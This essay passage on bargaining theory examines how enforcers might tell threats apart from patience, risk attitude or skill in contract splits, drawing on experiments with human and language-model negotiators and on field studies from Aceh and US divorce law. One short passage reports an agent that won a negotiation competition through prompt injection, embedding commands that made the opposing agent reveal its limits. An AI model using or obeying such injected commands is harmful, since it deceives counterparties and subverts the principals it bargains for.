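Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied four things together: the cost of delay, the outside options, the chance that talks would end by themselves, and who moved first. The results largely refuted the predictions of game theory, and the bargainers often wasted money. Players without an outside option demanded more than they should have, and players with one seemed to expect this. Still, where the theory predicted a larger difference between two versions of the game, behaviour tended to differ more. The theory therefore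 ranked situations better than it predicted amounts, but an enforcer needs the amounts to measure a skew.

*How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2013) examines how far off the amounts can be. Subjects bargained repeatedly against changing opponents. In each game the experimenters drew unequal disagreement payoffs at random, and both sides knew these payoffs and the size of the pie. Some subjects played a demand game like the second stage of Nash's 1953 model, and others bargained more freely. Nobody in the demand game chooses whether to leave, so the outside option principle gives no reason to expect the disagreement payoffs to be irrelevant.

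Subjects responded only about half as much as theory predicts, both to their own disagreement payoff and to their opponent's. An extra dollar of disagreement payoff should have raised a subject's share of the agreement by 50 cents, but it raised it by about 25. The effect persisted with experience and under moderate changes in the stakes. Anbarci and Feltovich prove that ordinary expected-utility models can't explain it, even if they allow for risk aversion. A simple model can explain it if people also care about the other side's payoff.

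If the two firms responded this weakly, party 1's share would be 50 plus a quarter of the difference between the disagreement payoffs, instead of 50 plus half of it. The price war makes that difference 40, so the contract would be 60–40. An enforcer who trusts Nash's formula expects 55–45 without a threat, finds a skew of 5, and estimates a net threat of 10. The true figure is 30. To recover it, the enforcer would have to lower the benchmark to 52.5 and multiply the resulting skew of 7.5 by four. Any error in the observed split or the benchmark would also be multiplied by four, making the estimate less reliable.

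An enforcer can also wrongly suspect extortion when bargainers respond only weakly to their outside options. Suppose party 1 honestly earns 50 a year throughout the talks and party 2 earns 10. Nash's formula predicts a 70–30 split, but they sign at 60–40. The enforcer seems to have evidence that party 2 extorted 10 a year from party 1, but the parties simply settled closer to an even split than the formula predicts.

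It isn't clear how far the factor of a half applies outside the laboratory. The subjects were individuals playing for modest sums, and their fallbacks were drawn at random. Managers who answer to shareholders may care less about the other side's payoff. A victim may also react differently to a deliberate threat than to bad luck. An enforcer would need to measure the response in the market it polices before correcting for it.

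### Closing off the other side's alternatives

Instead of threatening to wreck party 2's deal with another firm, party 1 could sign exclusive contracts before the talks begin with every firm that might have worked with party 2. If party 2 would otherwise have had an offer of 60, the split moves from 40–60 to 55–45, just as it did under the threat. Competition law allows most exclusive contracts and restricts them mainly when a powerful firm uses them to shut out rivals, so party 1 may well have broken no law.

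Strictly speaking, this is not an unexecuted threat, because party 2 loses its alternatives whether or not it gives in, and party 1 never has to say "if you refuse". An enforcer will correctly calculate no skew if they compare the contract with the alternatives on the day of signing, and a skew of 15 if they use the alternatives from before the exclusive contracts.

An enforcer can apply Elhauge's question about threats to the earlier contracts instead, by asking whether party 1 would have signed them if they could not affect its terms with party 2. Suppose the contracts cost party 1 a net 5 a year before counting any benefits. If they also secure supplies worth 8 a year, party 1 would have signed them anyway, and party 2's weaker position is a side effect. If their only benefit to party 1 is the extra 15 it gets from party 2, it would not have signed them without that effect.

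The outside option principle gives a further clue about motive. If party 2's best alternative had been worth only 30, closing it off would have left the split at 55–45, and party 1 would have had no bargaining reason to pay for it. The clue is weaker if the contracts also take away customers who would have kept party 2 in business during the talks, because party 1 gains 50 cents in the final terms for each dollar of that income it removes, however little party 2 earns.

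A party can also gain leverage by improving its own alternatives, which most people would call good preparation. Morita and Servátka (2014) ran an experiment in which a seller could invest in an outside option before bargaining with a buyer. If both care only about money, the investment should leave the seller better off. They expected buyers to be less generous if they saw the investment as opportunistic, and the results supported this overall. The same outside option may therefore lead to different terms depending on how its owner got it, which neither of the two standard formulas allows for.

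The split is probably the wrong place to look for lawful exclusive contracts. These are signed, dated documents that a competition authority can examine directly. Inferring them from a 55–45 split would be harder and would still leave open whether anyone should object to them.

### Groups that could leave together

When three or more parties bargain, some may be able to leave and make a deal among themselves. Ray and Vohra ask how this should affect the terms. In one of their examples, scaled to a total of 100, three parties can share the total if they all agree. Parties 1 and 2 could make 80 without party 3, but no other pair or single party could make anything.

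If the pair's alternative is ignored, each party gets 33.3. If the 80 goes into the disagreement point, the pair gets 80 plus half of the remaining 20, and the split is 45–45–10. Ray and Vohra reject the second treatment. In their solution, the parties maximise the product of their gains over their individual disagreement payoffs, but only among agreements that no group would leave. The pair's alternative therefore sets the minimum the pair will accept, but gains are not measured from it.

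The result depends on what the pair could credibly do. If parties 1 and 2 could divide their 80 however they liked, they would have to get at least 80 between them, and the split would be 40–40–20. But Ray and Vohra argue that the pair would have to bargain over its 80 as well, and would settle on 40 each. Giving one of them 40 is then enough to stop the pair from leaving, because that party would gain nothing by going. The split is therefore 40–30–30 or 30–40–30.

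An enforcer could easily misread that outcome as the result of pressure on one party. Parties 1 and 2 are identical, yet one gets 40 and the other gets only 30, the same as party 3, who had no alternatives. If the pair could make only 60 without party 3, each would get 30 by leaving, which is less than an equal share of the 100. Their alternative would then have no effect, just as party 1's outside option of 30 had none.

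Ray and Vohra derive this treatment from standard axioms plus one new one. Suppose the parties choose one agreement over another, and no group could gain by leaving either. Then scaling up everyone's payoffs in both agreements must not reverse the choice, provided the groups' alternatives stay the same. Ray and Vohra leave open whether to subtract the alternative for individuals, but the axiom settles the question for groups. They use "threat" to mean only a better deal that a group could take for itself. The model doesn't cover how the group's departure would affect those left behind, so a pair that threatened to ruin party 3 when it left would need a different analysis.

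The voting rule also affects whether a good outside option helps a party. Researchers at the University of Nottingham have studied groups in which a majority can decide, using both theory and experiments. When everyone has to agree, a party with a high disagreement payoff gets more, because it can veto anything worse. When a majority is enough, the others may leave that party out because it demands more for its vote, and it can end up worse off than if its disagreement payoff had been low. An enforcer who saw such a party get very little might suspect that the others had threatened it, when they had only formed a majority with someone who would accept less.

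## How do differences in patience, risk attitude and skill mislead an enforcer?

An enforcer that has found the right disagreement point still has to predict how the parties will divide the surplus. The 55–45 benchmark assumes that the two firms share their surplus of 70 equally, but honest firms may have unequal bargaining weights. If party 1's weight were 0.6, it would get 62 without threatening anyone. Each error of 0.1 in the weight moves the predicted split by 7 points, about half of what the threatened price war was worth to party 1.

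### Why the impatient party gets less

The standard explanation of unequal weights comes from Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982). Binmore and colleagues built on its game of alternating offers, but here delay may hurt one party more than the other. A party's *discount factor*, δ, is what a dollar received one round later is worth to it now. A more patient party has a δ closer to 1.

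Osborne's University of Toronto lecture slides start with a game of only two rounds. Party 1 makes an offer, and if party 2 refuses, party 2 makes the final one. Party 1 would have to accept whatever it got, so party 2 could take the whole surplus. If party 2 loses nothing by waiting, it will refuse anything less in the first round too. But if δ₂ is 0.9, getting the whole surplus a round later is worth only as much to party 2 as getting 90% of it now, so party 1 can keep 10% by offering the rest immediately.

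Now suppose there is no final round. Let x be the fraction of the surplus that party 1 keeps when it proposes, and y the fraction that party 2 keeps when it proposes. Each proposer has to offer the other party exactly what waiting would be worth:

1 − x = δ₂y and 1 − y = δ₁x.

Solving the two equations gives

x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂).

Rubinstein proved that this is the only outcome if neither party believes empty threats, and that the parties agree on it at once.

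Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky showed in 1986 what happens when offers follow each other quickly. Write r for a party's discount rate, the percentage by which money loses value to it for each year of delay. Over a short interval, 1 − δ is roughly r times the length of the interval. The length cancels out, and party 1's weight becomes

r₂ / (r₁ + r₂).

The 70–30 contract gives party 1 a gain of 50 out of the surplus of 70, a weight of about 0.71. Party 1 would have that weight if party 2 were 2.5 times as impatient, for instance if party 1 could borrow at 4% a year and party 2 at 10%. The firms keep earning 20 and 10 respectively during the talks, so delay only postpones the gain from the deal. With one offer a month, party 1 would get 70.1 if it made the first offer and 69.9 if party 2 did. A large company and a small one can easily face interest rates that far apart, so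 a difference in patience is a serious alternative to the price war as an explanation for the contract.

The split is even more sensitive if waiting costs each side a fixed amount per round, such as lawyers' fees. Rubinstein showed that party 1 then gets everything if its cost is lower than party 2's. The two firms would sign at 90–10 even if their lawyers charged party 1 $1,000 a round and party 2 $1,001. Real bargainers are unlikely to be so exact, but the result shows that a tiny difference in costs may be enough to explain an extreme split.

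Impatience can also hide a threat. Suppose party 1 discounts at 7% and party 2 at 4%, which gives party 1 a bargaining weight of 4/11. Without a threat, party 1 would get about 45. The threatened price war moves the disagreement point to (15, −25) and the surplus to 110, so party 1 gets 15 + 40 = 55. The result is the 55–45 split that the enforcer regards as innocent.

The bargaining procedure also matters, at least when talks are slow. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, Miettinen and Perea (2015) let both parties publicly commit to a share before each round, at a small cost. The advantage then moves from the party that makes the first offer to the one that responds. If both have a discount factor of 0.9, the first proposer gets 47% of the surplus instead of 53%.

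### Why the cautious party gets less

Waiting can hurt even a patient party, because talks sometimes collapse. If the joint venture has a 6% chance per year of falling through for good, that risk adds 6 percentage points to both firms' discount rates. With borrowing costs of 4% and 10%, party 1's weight falls from 10/14 to 16/26, and the split moves from 70–30 to 63–37. An enforcer that knew the borrowing costs but overlooked the risk would expect 70–30, and might suspect that party 2 had threatened party 1.

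Attitudes to risk also matter because negotiations can collapse. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that under Nash's rule, a party does better when its opponent becomes more averse to risk. Rasmusen gets the same result from a model in which each side chooses how tough to be. Toughness raises a party's share but also the chance of no deal, so a party that is more averse to risk settles for less.

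Suppose party 2 values a gain of g at g to the power 0.4, so that each extra dollar matters less to it than the last. Nash's rule then maximises

(x₁ − 20) × (x₂ − 10)^0.4,

which gives party 1 a fraction 1/1.4 of the surplus. That is again 50 out of 70, and the contract is again 70–30.

A party with this attitude would give up an even chance of gaining 50 for a certain gain of 9. A family firm's owner with everything at stake might do so, but a large company with many shareholders would have little reason to. The enforcer can therefore sometimes reject extreme caution as an explanation, but a 10% interest rate is ordinary enough that the enforcer would need to check before rejecting it.

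The table sets these cases beside the price war:

| What lies behind the contract | Disagreement point | Party 1's weight | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat, equal weights | (20, 10) | 1/2 | 55–45 |
| Party 1 threatens a price war | (15, −25) | 1/2 | 70–30 |
| Party 2 is 2.5 times as impatient | (20, 10) | 5/7 | 70–30 |
| Party 2 values its gain to the power 0.4 | (20, 10) | 5/7 | 70–30 |
| Party 1 threatens a price war but is 1.75 times as impatient | (15, −25) | 4/11 | 55–45 |

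### Can an enforcer measure patience separately?

The terms of a deal depend on how patient each side thinks the other is. An enforcer can reasonably start with a firm's borrowing costs, which appear in its accounts, but they don't show how patient the other side believed the firm to be. *One-Sided Uncertainty and Delay in Reputational Bargaining* discusses an earlier result about a party that doesn't know its opponent's discount rate. If offers come quickly, that party does as badly as it would against the strongest opponent it considers possible.

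Suppose party 2 discounts at 10% and thinks party 1's rate could be 4% or 10%. Party 2 will settle for 30 even if party 1's true rate is 10%. An enforcer that measured both rates correctly would then predict a 55–45 split and find a skew of 15, although nobody had made a threat.

People may not follow the formula even when the rates and beliefs are correct. In *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, players had unequal discount factors. Learning and fairness shaped the results along with rational calculation, and the model that fitted the data included a bias towards refusing unequal offers.

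Software agents respond weakly to patience too. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between agents built on nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller bargained over a quantity and a total payment, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. Only the buyer knew how strong demand was. In most of the experiments, each agent's instructions stated both sides' discount factors.

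When the buyer's discount factor was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, buyers got 71% of the surplus on average. When the discount factors were reversed, they got 40%. Theory predicted 91% and 13%, so the buyers' share changed in the predicted direction but only by about 40% of the predicted amount. If the two firms' agents responded as weakly, borrowing costs of 4% and 10% would produce a split of about 61–39. An enforcer that trusted the formula would expect 70–30 and would excuse nine percentage points that patience had not caused.

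Liang and Xu report that patience accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the agents divided the surplus, but the factors in this analysis explained only about 15% of the total variation. The unexplained variation includes differences between developers' models and the randomness of the agents' replies. An enforcer would therefore have learned little about any single contract from knowing both sides' patience.

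A firm that delegates bargaining to software can also choose how patient its agent will be. Liang and Xu distinguish the owner's real cost of delay from the discount factor in the agent's instructions. They varied the discount factor in one side's instructions and kept the other side's at 0.9. When the owner's true discount factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models did best as sellers, on average, with instructions that set it at 0.9. The best instructions for buyers varied by model, and some buyers did better when instructed to be less patient than their owners. So a firm's accounts may show its real cost of delay, but the enforcer would need the agent's instructions to know how patient the agent was when it bargained.

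### When one party causes the other's hurry

Impatience isn't always an innocent explanation, because one party can cause the other's. Suppose both parties could borrow at 4% until party 1 stopped paying what it owed party 2 under an older contract. Party 2 ran short of cash, its bank raised its rate to 10%, and the parties then agreed to a 70–30 split in party 1's favor. An enforcer that uses the rates on the day of signing will predict 70–30 and find no skew. If it uses the rates from before the payments stopped, it will predict 55–45 and find a skew of 15 points.

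Here too, the enforcer can ask Elhauge's question of whether party 1 would have withheld the money if doing so could not affect the terms of the venture. If party 1 was itself short of cash, party 2's hurry was a side effect of that shortage. If party 1 had plenty of cash and paid every other supplier on time, it probably withheld the money to get better terms.

Now suppose party 1 only threatens to stop paying if the talks drag on. Party 2 expects its borrowing costs to rise if it refuses, so it signs at 70–30 immediately. Because it never has to borrow at 10%, the accounts show a 4% rate for both parties. Correcting for measured patience therefore leaves the skew in place, which helps an enforcer looking for unexecuted threats. If party 1 had actually stopped paying, the same correction would remove the skew and could clear party 1 of harm it had already done.

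Patience and coercion are hard to separate when each party partly controls how much the other loses by waiting, as in Busch and Wen's model. If the threat of a price war makes party 2 eager to sign, someone who sees only that eagerness could easily take party 2 for an impatient firm.

A deadline can also create urgency. In the two-round game, the party that makes the last offer can take the whole surplus, so a firm might invent a deadline and arrange to make the last offer before it. As with the unpaid bills, the enforcer would want to know whether the deadline would have existed without the bargaining.

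Language-model agents don't always react sensibly to deadlines. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a job offer within four to six minutes. Agents running on a version of GPT-5.1 closed 4% of deals when they knew only the total time, and 32% when they were also told the remaining time at every turn. When the limit was on the number of turns instead of the minutes, they closed about 99%.

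The updates hardly changed the combined value of the final offers to the two sides. That total doesn't show how the two sides split the value, and both agents were under the same time pressure. The experiment therefore leaves open whether an agent in a hurry gives better terms to one that isn't, which an enforcer would need to know.

### What a better negotiator is worth

Two firms with the same interest rates and the same attitude to risk can still get different terms if one bargains better. Rasmusen allows for this with a parameter for "bargaining strength". An enforcer could attribute almost any lopsided contract to bargaining strength by choosing the right value for such a parameter, so it is useful only if someone can measure it. Researchers can now come close to measuring it with language models, because they can replace one negotiator with another and keep everything else the same.

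In *Project Deal* (2026), 69 Anthropic employees let AI agents sell their belongings and buy from colleagues. Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, each employee had an even chance of getting an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time, or on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The median price was only $12. In one case, a seller's agent sold a broken folding bike to the same buyer for $38 when it ran on Haiku and $65 when it ran on Opus.

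An enforcer comparing those two contracts would see the price rise by 70% even though the bike and the people were the same. Complaints from the losing side wouldn't help it much either, because participants rated the two models' deals as about equally fair. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both parties, Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06.

Liang and Xu found that buyers running on GPT-5-mini got 35% of the surplus when the sellers ran on the stronger GPT-5.2. When the models were swapped, buyers got 52%, a shift of 17 percentage points. For the two firms, with their surplus of 70, the same shift would be about 12, compared with 15 for the price war.

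When both sides used the same model, buyers got an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. All the models faced the same mix of conditions, so in theory these averages should have been equal. An enforcer that knows two firms used the same model still can't assume they had equal bargaining weights.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025) tested nine older models in negotiations over real cars, homes and electronic devices. In the baseline, DeepSeek-R1 played both buyer and seller. Weaker buyers paid 1–2% more than in the baseline, while weaker sellers accepted 7–14% less. How lopsided a price is may therefore depend on which side negotiated poorly as well as on how poorly it negotiated.

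Zhu and colleagues also varied the budget in the buyer's instructions. Agents with more to spend got smaller discounts, and the average discount differed by nearly 9 percentage points between budgets. Part of this difference arises because a buyer with little money can complete only cheap purchases. But some agents revealed a large budget when the seller asked, and then paid more than the list price. An enforcer could mistake such a price for the result of a threat.

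It isn't settled whether generally more capable models bargain better. Zhu and colleagues found that larger versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 got better deals than smaller ones. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistent link between a model's size and its results. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the more capable model had the advantage when both came from OpenAI, but capability didn't predict the winner when the models came from different developers. Alibaba's leading model kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to the other two developers' leading models. An enforcer would have to test the particular models instead of relying on their general reputation.

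*LLM Rationalis?* compared four language models with human negotiators and found that the models opened at the extremes of the range of possible agreements and aimed for fixed points, however much leverage they had. If agents really ignored leverage, an enforcer couldn't infer the disagreement point from their terms, and even a real threat might not skew them. Liang and Xu's agents did respond to changes in patience, so this can't be true of all models.

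### How an owner's instructions change the terms

A firm can also change how its agent bargains without changing the model. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 people wrote instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini, and the agents negotiated with each other about 120,000 times. Among agents that reached a deal, those with more dominant instructions claimed more value and those with warmer instructions claimed less. The warmer agents reached deals more often, but an enforcer who saw only signed contracts would miss this.

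In *Project Deal*, by contrast, aggressive instructions had no significant effect on prices after Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave them. The two studies used different models. The contestants also had time to test and refine their instructions, while Anthropic's employees gave theirs in an interview of less than ten minutes.

The agent that claimed the most value in the competition used *prompt injection*. It put commands in its messages that made the other agent reveal what it was prepared to offer, then pressed for those terms. It threatened nobody, but this is closer to hacking than to bargaining well. An enforcer that proved the resulting skew was not due to chance could still be wrong to call it coercion.

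Weak agents also sometimes accept less than they would earn without a deal, even when nobody has threatened them. This undermines what otherwise seems the surest sign of a threat, since a party that accepts such a deal seems to have feared something worse than no deal. In Liang and Xu's experiments, failure to agree always paid zero, so no agent had anything worse to fear. The instructions also required agents to refuse loss-making contracts. Yet when the least capable models bargained with copies of themselves, one side accepted a loss in 19% of negotiations, and for GPT-4o-mini the figure was 36%. The leading models never did so against their own copies, so a loss-making contract is much better evidence of a threat when a competent agent signed it.

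### Can an enforcer measure skill separately?

*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a test that separates an agent's skill from its circumstances. Each of 13 agents bargained over a price with the same simulated opponents, whose worst acceptable price, urgency and aggressiveness were hidden. The opponents followed the same rules each time, so differences in the results came from the agents. The leading models closed nearly all possible deals, but they differed in how much of the surplus they won and how accurately they judged the opponent.

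A competition authority could test two firms' agents this way, which would be hard to do with human managers. But success against a standard opponent may not predict success against a particular rival. In Liang and Xu's experiments, Google's leading model got 54% of the surplus as a buyer against a copy of itself and 67% against the leading models of OpenAI and Alibaba.

If both firms had kept their agents and instructions, the authority could have the same agents negotiate the venture again with the price war ruled out. If they still agreed on a split of about 70–30, the authority would not need a threat to explain the contract.

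## What can many bargains show that one cannot?

Few enforcers can replay a negotiation with the same software agents, but many have records of a large number of real deals. They can average the deals between the same two parties to reduce the effects of chance, or compare the terms one firm reaches with different partners. They can also check whether the terms change when one side becomes more or less able to do harm.

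### One odd split among thousands

Suppose an enforcer watches 10,000 pairs of firms like the two in the joint venture, and in 1% of the pairs party 1 has threatened party 2. The 1% is illustrative, since nobody knows the true figure. Without a threat, party 1's share averages 55, with a standard deviation of 10, so it falls between 45 and 65 in about two thirds of those cases. A threat adds 15 points to party 1's share.

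With one deal per pair, the enforcer might flag any share that only 5% of innocent pairs would exceed, a common standard in statistics. If the splits follow a bell curve, the cutoff is 16.45 points above the average, at about 71.5, so the 70–30 contract would not be flagged. Coerced pairs average 70, and 44 of the 100 exceed the cutoff. But so do 5% of the 9,900 innocent pairs, or 495. Only about 8% of the 539 flagged pairs were coerced.

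A prosecutor could truthfully tell a court that only one in twenty uncoerced pairs would have reached such a lopsided split, even though eleven out of twelve flagged pairs were not coerced. A flag is more likely to be correct where coercion is more common. If 10% of all pairs were coerced, about half of the flagged pairs would be coerced.

Suppose each pair has signed 25 deals, and the enforcer looks at each pair's average. Lucky and unlucky deals partly cancel out, so the standard deviation of the average is 10/√25, or 2 points. The enforcer can put the cutoff at 7.5 points, halfway between the innocent and coerced averages. It then catches practically all of the 100 coerced pairs and flags about one innocent pair, so about 99% of the flagged pairs are guilty.

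### Chance and lasting differences

This result assumes that the variation in a pair's outcomes is independent from one deal to the next. A negotiator who slept badly adds variation of this kind. But cheap credit, a good alternative partner or a better AI agent will probably favour the same firm in its next deal too, and averaging doesn't remove such differences.

Write F for the standard deviation of the fresh noise, L for that of the lasting differences between pairs, and n for the number of deals. The standard deviation of a pair's average is then

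√(L² + F²/n).

More deals shrink only the second term. The table applies this to the 10,000 pairs, keeping the standard deviation of a single deal at 10:

| Variation between innocent splits | Deals per pair | Cutoff above average | Coerced pairs flagged | Innocent pairs flagged | Guilty share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any mixture | 1 | 16.45 | 44 | 495 | 8% |
| All fresh (L = 0) | 25 | 7.5 | 100 | 1 | 99% |
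| Partly lasting (L = 5) | 25 | 7.5 | 92 | 774 | 11% |
| All lasting (L = 10) | 25 | 7.5 | 77 | 2,244 | 3% |

If all of the variation is lasting, the enforcer learns no more from 25 deals than from one, and the lower cutoff makes it flag more innocent pairs. Even lasting differences of 5 points cause most of this loss of accuracy. If the enforcer then raised the cutoff to 15, about 69% of the flagged pairs would be guilty, but it would miss half of the coerced pairs.

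An enforcer can estimate L and F from its records by comparing how much each pair's splits vary around that pair's average with how much the averages differ between pairs. It can then judge whether averaging will help, but not which lasting differences are innocent, because a standing threat also produces a lasting difference.

An enforcer can measure some innocent differences separately. For example, it can infer patience from the timing of settlements if both parties share one discount rate. But an enforcer needs a separate rate for each party, and to recover those, Merlo and Tang also have to assume that the parties in every recorded negotiation expect the same payoffs from the same circumstances.

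Averaging also dilutes a threat that party 1 makes only occasionally. If party 1 threatened party 2 in five of the 25 deals, the average would rise by 3 points instead of 15. A cutoff of 7.5 points would then catch about one coerced pair in a hundred, even if all the noise were independent from deal to deal.

### Comparing one firm's terms across partners

A firm that is patient or bargains well should get good terms from everyone. So if party 1 gets 70 from party 2 and only 55 from similar partners, its patience and skill can't fully explain the 70. Party 2 may be a weak bargainer, in which case other firms should also get good terms from it.

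The enforcer can combine the two comparisons to forecast what party 1 should get from party 2 without any special pressure between them. It starts with the 55 that an ordinary firm gets from another ordinary firm, then adds whatever extra party 1 gets from ordinary partners and whatever extra ordinary firms get from party 2.

The table applies this to three possible histories of the 70–30 contract. In the first, party 1 borrows at 4%, party 2 at 10% and ordinary firms at 7%, and the shares follow Rubinstein's formula. In the other two, every firm is equally patient.

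| Share of the first-named firm | Party 2 is impatient, no threat | Party 1 threatens only party 2 | Party 1 threatens every partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary firm with ordinary firm | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Party 1 with ordinary firm | 64.5 | 55 | 70 |
| Ordinary firm with party 2 | 61.2 | 55 | 55 |
| Forecast for party 1 with party 2 | 70.7 | 55 | 70 |
| Actual share | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Unexplained | −0.7 | 15 | 0 |

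The comparison finds almost no sign of a threat for the impatient pair and detects the threat against party 2 alone. But it also finds no threat when a firm threatens everybody, because that firm's extra 15 looks like ordinary bargaining strength. The method is therefore better at detecting that a firm coerces some parties more than others than at detecting coercion itself.

Comparing many bargains can also falsely indicate a threat. Suppose party 2 has built a factory whose output only party 1 can use. Party 2 is then in a weak position with party 1 and nobody else, so the comparison will show an unexplained gain for party 1 even if nobody made a threat.

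### When the power to do harm changes

An event that changes only what one party could do to the other avoids most of these problems. Suppose party 1 could fight a price war only because it kept an old factory in reserve, and the factory burns down. The factory stood idle in normal times, so party 1's earnings without a deal or a price war stay at 20. The next contract should be 55–45 if the threat produced the original 70–30 contract, and still 70–30 if patience produced it.

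If the fire destroyed only part of the factory and reduced the possible damage from 35 to 15, party 1's share should fall by half the difference, to 60.

Other things may change in the same year, so the enforcer needs to compare party 1 with similar firms that had no fire. If party 1's share falls by 18 points while the other firms' shares fall by 3 because interest rates moved, the fire accounts for the remaining 15 points. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*. When the change comes from outside, as the fire does, they call the situation a *natural experiment*.

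It matters more to know what the event changed than how far the split moved, because Party 1 would also drop from 70 to 55 if it had made no threat but had lost another source of income worth 30 a year. Most of the field evidence comes from events that changed people's alternatives, although the evidence on illegal payments on Indonesian roads is an exception.

### Armed officers on the roads of Aceh

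In August 2005, a peace agreement ended a 30-year civil war in Aceh, a province at the northern tip of Sumatra. By January 2006 the government had withdrawn 31,690 of the 55,480 soldiers and police stationed there. Many of them had worked at checkpoints where truck drivers had to pay to get through.

For *The Simple Economics of Extortion*, Olken and Barron (2009) had local surveyors ride along on 304 trips from November 2005 to July 2006. The surveyors posed as drivers' assistants and recorded more than 6,000 illegal payments, totaling about $40 per trip, or 13% of the trip's cost.

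At a typical checkpoint the driver offered between $0.55 and $1.10, in cash or cigarettes. In 87% of cases the officer accepted without discussion. Officers mentioned a specific violation in only 21 of 5,387 payments. But drivers reported beatings for paying too little or nothing, and an officer could also delay the truck or write a ticket that would make the driver lose several days of work. Most of these payments therefore look like responses to threats that officers didn't need to state.

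The withdrawal reduced the number of people making threats, not the harm each of them could do. On the road from Meulaboh to Medan, the number of checkpoints in Aceh fell from about 31 per trip to 2.5. The rest of the road runs through North Sumatra, where the government withdrew nobody. There, the average payment at a checkpoint rose by very roughly 5–8% for every 10% fall in the number of checkpoints on the whole route.

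Olken and Barron explain this as ordinary pricing. Each checkpoint charges a share of what the trip is worth to the driver, and a driver who has fewer other officers to pay has more left to charge for. They estimate that higher prices cancelled about 36% of what drivers would otherwise have saved. The officers in North Sumatra had become no more dangerous, so an enforcer would have been wrong to take a larger payment as a sign of a worse threat.

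A second comparison more closely resembles the case of the burnt factory. Olken and Barron compared payments at the same checkpoint in the same month and direction, adjusting for the overall level of payments on each trip so that the driver, truck and cargo could not explain the differences. Payments were about 17% higher when an officer visibly had a gun, and about 5% higher for each additional officer.

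Both results fit the idea of a net threat. A gun increases the harm an officer can do, and extra colleagues make that harm easier to carry out, because one officer can chase a truck while the others stop the next one. Neither a gun nor extra colleagues give the officer a better honest alternative.

Guns might instead be more common on dangerous stretches of road, where drivers would pay more for protection. If so, drivers should also pay more at one checkpoint when an officer at the next has a gun, but Olken and Barron found no such effect. Still, the guns were not assigned at random, and an officer may show one on days when he has already decided to ask for more.

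A small payment is poor evidence that nobody made a threat, so anyone who looks for threats only in lopsided terms may miss some. On the Meulaboh road, payments rose by about 16% from the start of a trip to its end, as one would expect if officers bargain over whatever value the trip has left. (The other road showed no clear pattern.) Using a model in which a driver who refuses to pay loses the whole cargo, Olken and Barron calculated from this rise that an officer's bargaining weight was only 0.005, which they call a puzzle. By that estimate, armed men who could stop a shipment took about half a percent of the surplus at each checkpoint.

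Besides the payments, the surveyors noted the guns, the number of officers, who ran each checkpoint and whether anyone haggled, and the researchers knew from the start that the payments were illegal. Because the researchers could observe the power to do harm, the study could show that payments respond to it. Nobody has shown that the payments alone would have revealed which officers had guns. Payments also varied more between checkpoints than at the same checkpoint over time, so averaging over many trips would have left much of the variation.

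### Easier divorce

Starting in 1969, many American states let one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, Stevenson and Wolfers (2006) treated the reforms in 36 states and the District of Columbia as 37 experiments and used 14 other states for comparison.

Theories of marriage disagree about who gains when leaving becomes easier. In some, spouses who can't agree stay together but stop cooperating (sleeping on the couch, for example), so divorce law doesn't affect their bargain. In others, divorce is an outside option that shapes the bargain, so making it easier strengthens whichever spouse wants to leave.

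Over the 20 years after a reform, women's suicide rate was on average 8–10% lower than it would otherwise have been, and the effect grew with time. Domestic violence by both husbands and wives fell by about 30%. The number of women murdered by their partners fell by about 10%, although this decline may have begun before the laws changed. There was no clear effect on men's suicide rate.

Stevenson and Wolfers had death records, police reports and two surveys about violence, but no information about how couples divided money or work, or what they threatened. The surveys date from 1976 and 1985, and 31 states had changed their laws before the first one. The surveys also covered only couples living together, so violence could have fallen because violent marriages ended. Stevenson and Wolfers doubt this is the full explanation, because more than 10% of couples reported some violence and the rise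 in divorce was small.

Later work has made the numbers less certain. Goodman-Bacon (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing*, repeated the suicide analysis and found about 3 fewer deaths a year per million women, from an average of 52. He also found that the standard method understates the effect of later reforms, because it compares the states that adopted them with states that reformed earlier, where suicide was still falling as a result of their own reforms. Correcting for this brings the estimate to about 5 fewer deaths.

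But when Goodman-Bacon weighted states by population, the estimate shrank to 0.35, partly because of California's large influence. California also changed its abortion law, its waiting period for divorce and its rules on marital property in 1969, so it is hard to attribute the result to any one reform. Even the effect on divorce rates is in doubt, since Lee and Solon, in *The Fragility of Estimated Effects of Unilateral Divorce Laws on Divorce Rates*, found such estimates "extremely fragile" when they varied the statistical method.

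Even exact estimates would not isolate the effect of threats. Easier divorce gives an abused spouse a better alternative and also makes that spouse's threat to leave more believable, and the study measures both effects together.

### Women's wages and violence at home

Wages change a person's alternatives without changing the law. A woman who could support herself has less to fear from a separation, and this may give her more say at home even if she never takes a job. Her say should depend on the wage she could earn relative to her partner's.

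Hospital records from California fit this prediction. Between 1990 and 2003, admissions of women who had been assaulted fell more in counties where demand for labour had raised women's wages relative to men's. The comparison uses wage growth in each industry in the rest of the state, combined with the mix of industries in which a county's men and women worked in 1990. It does not use actual wages because abuse can itself reduce what a woman earns.

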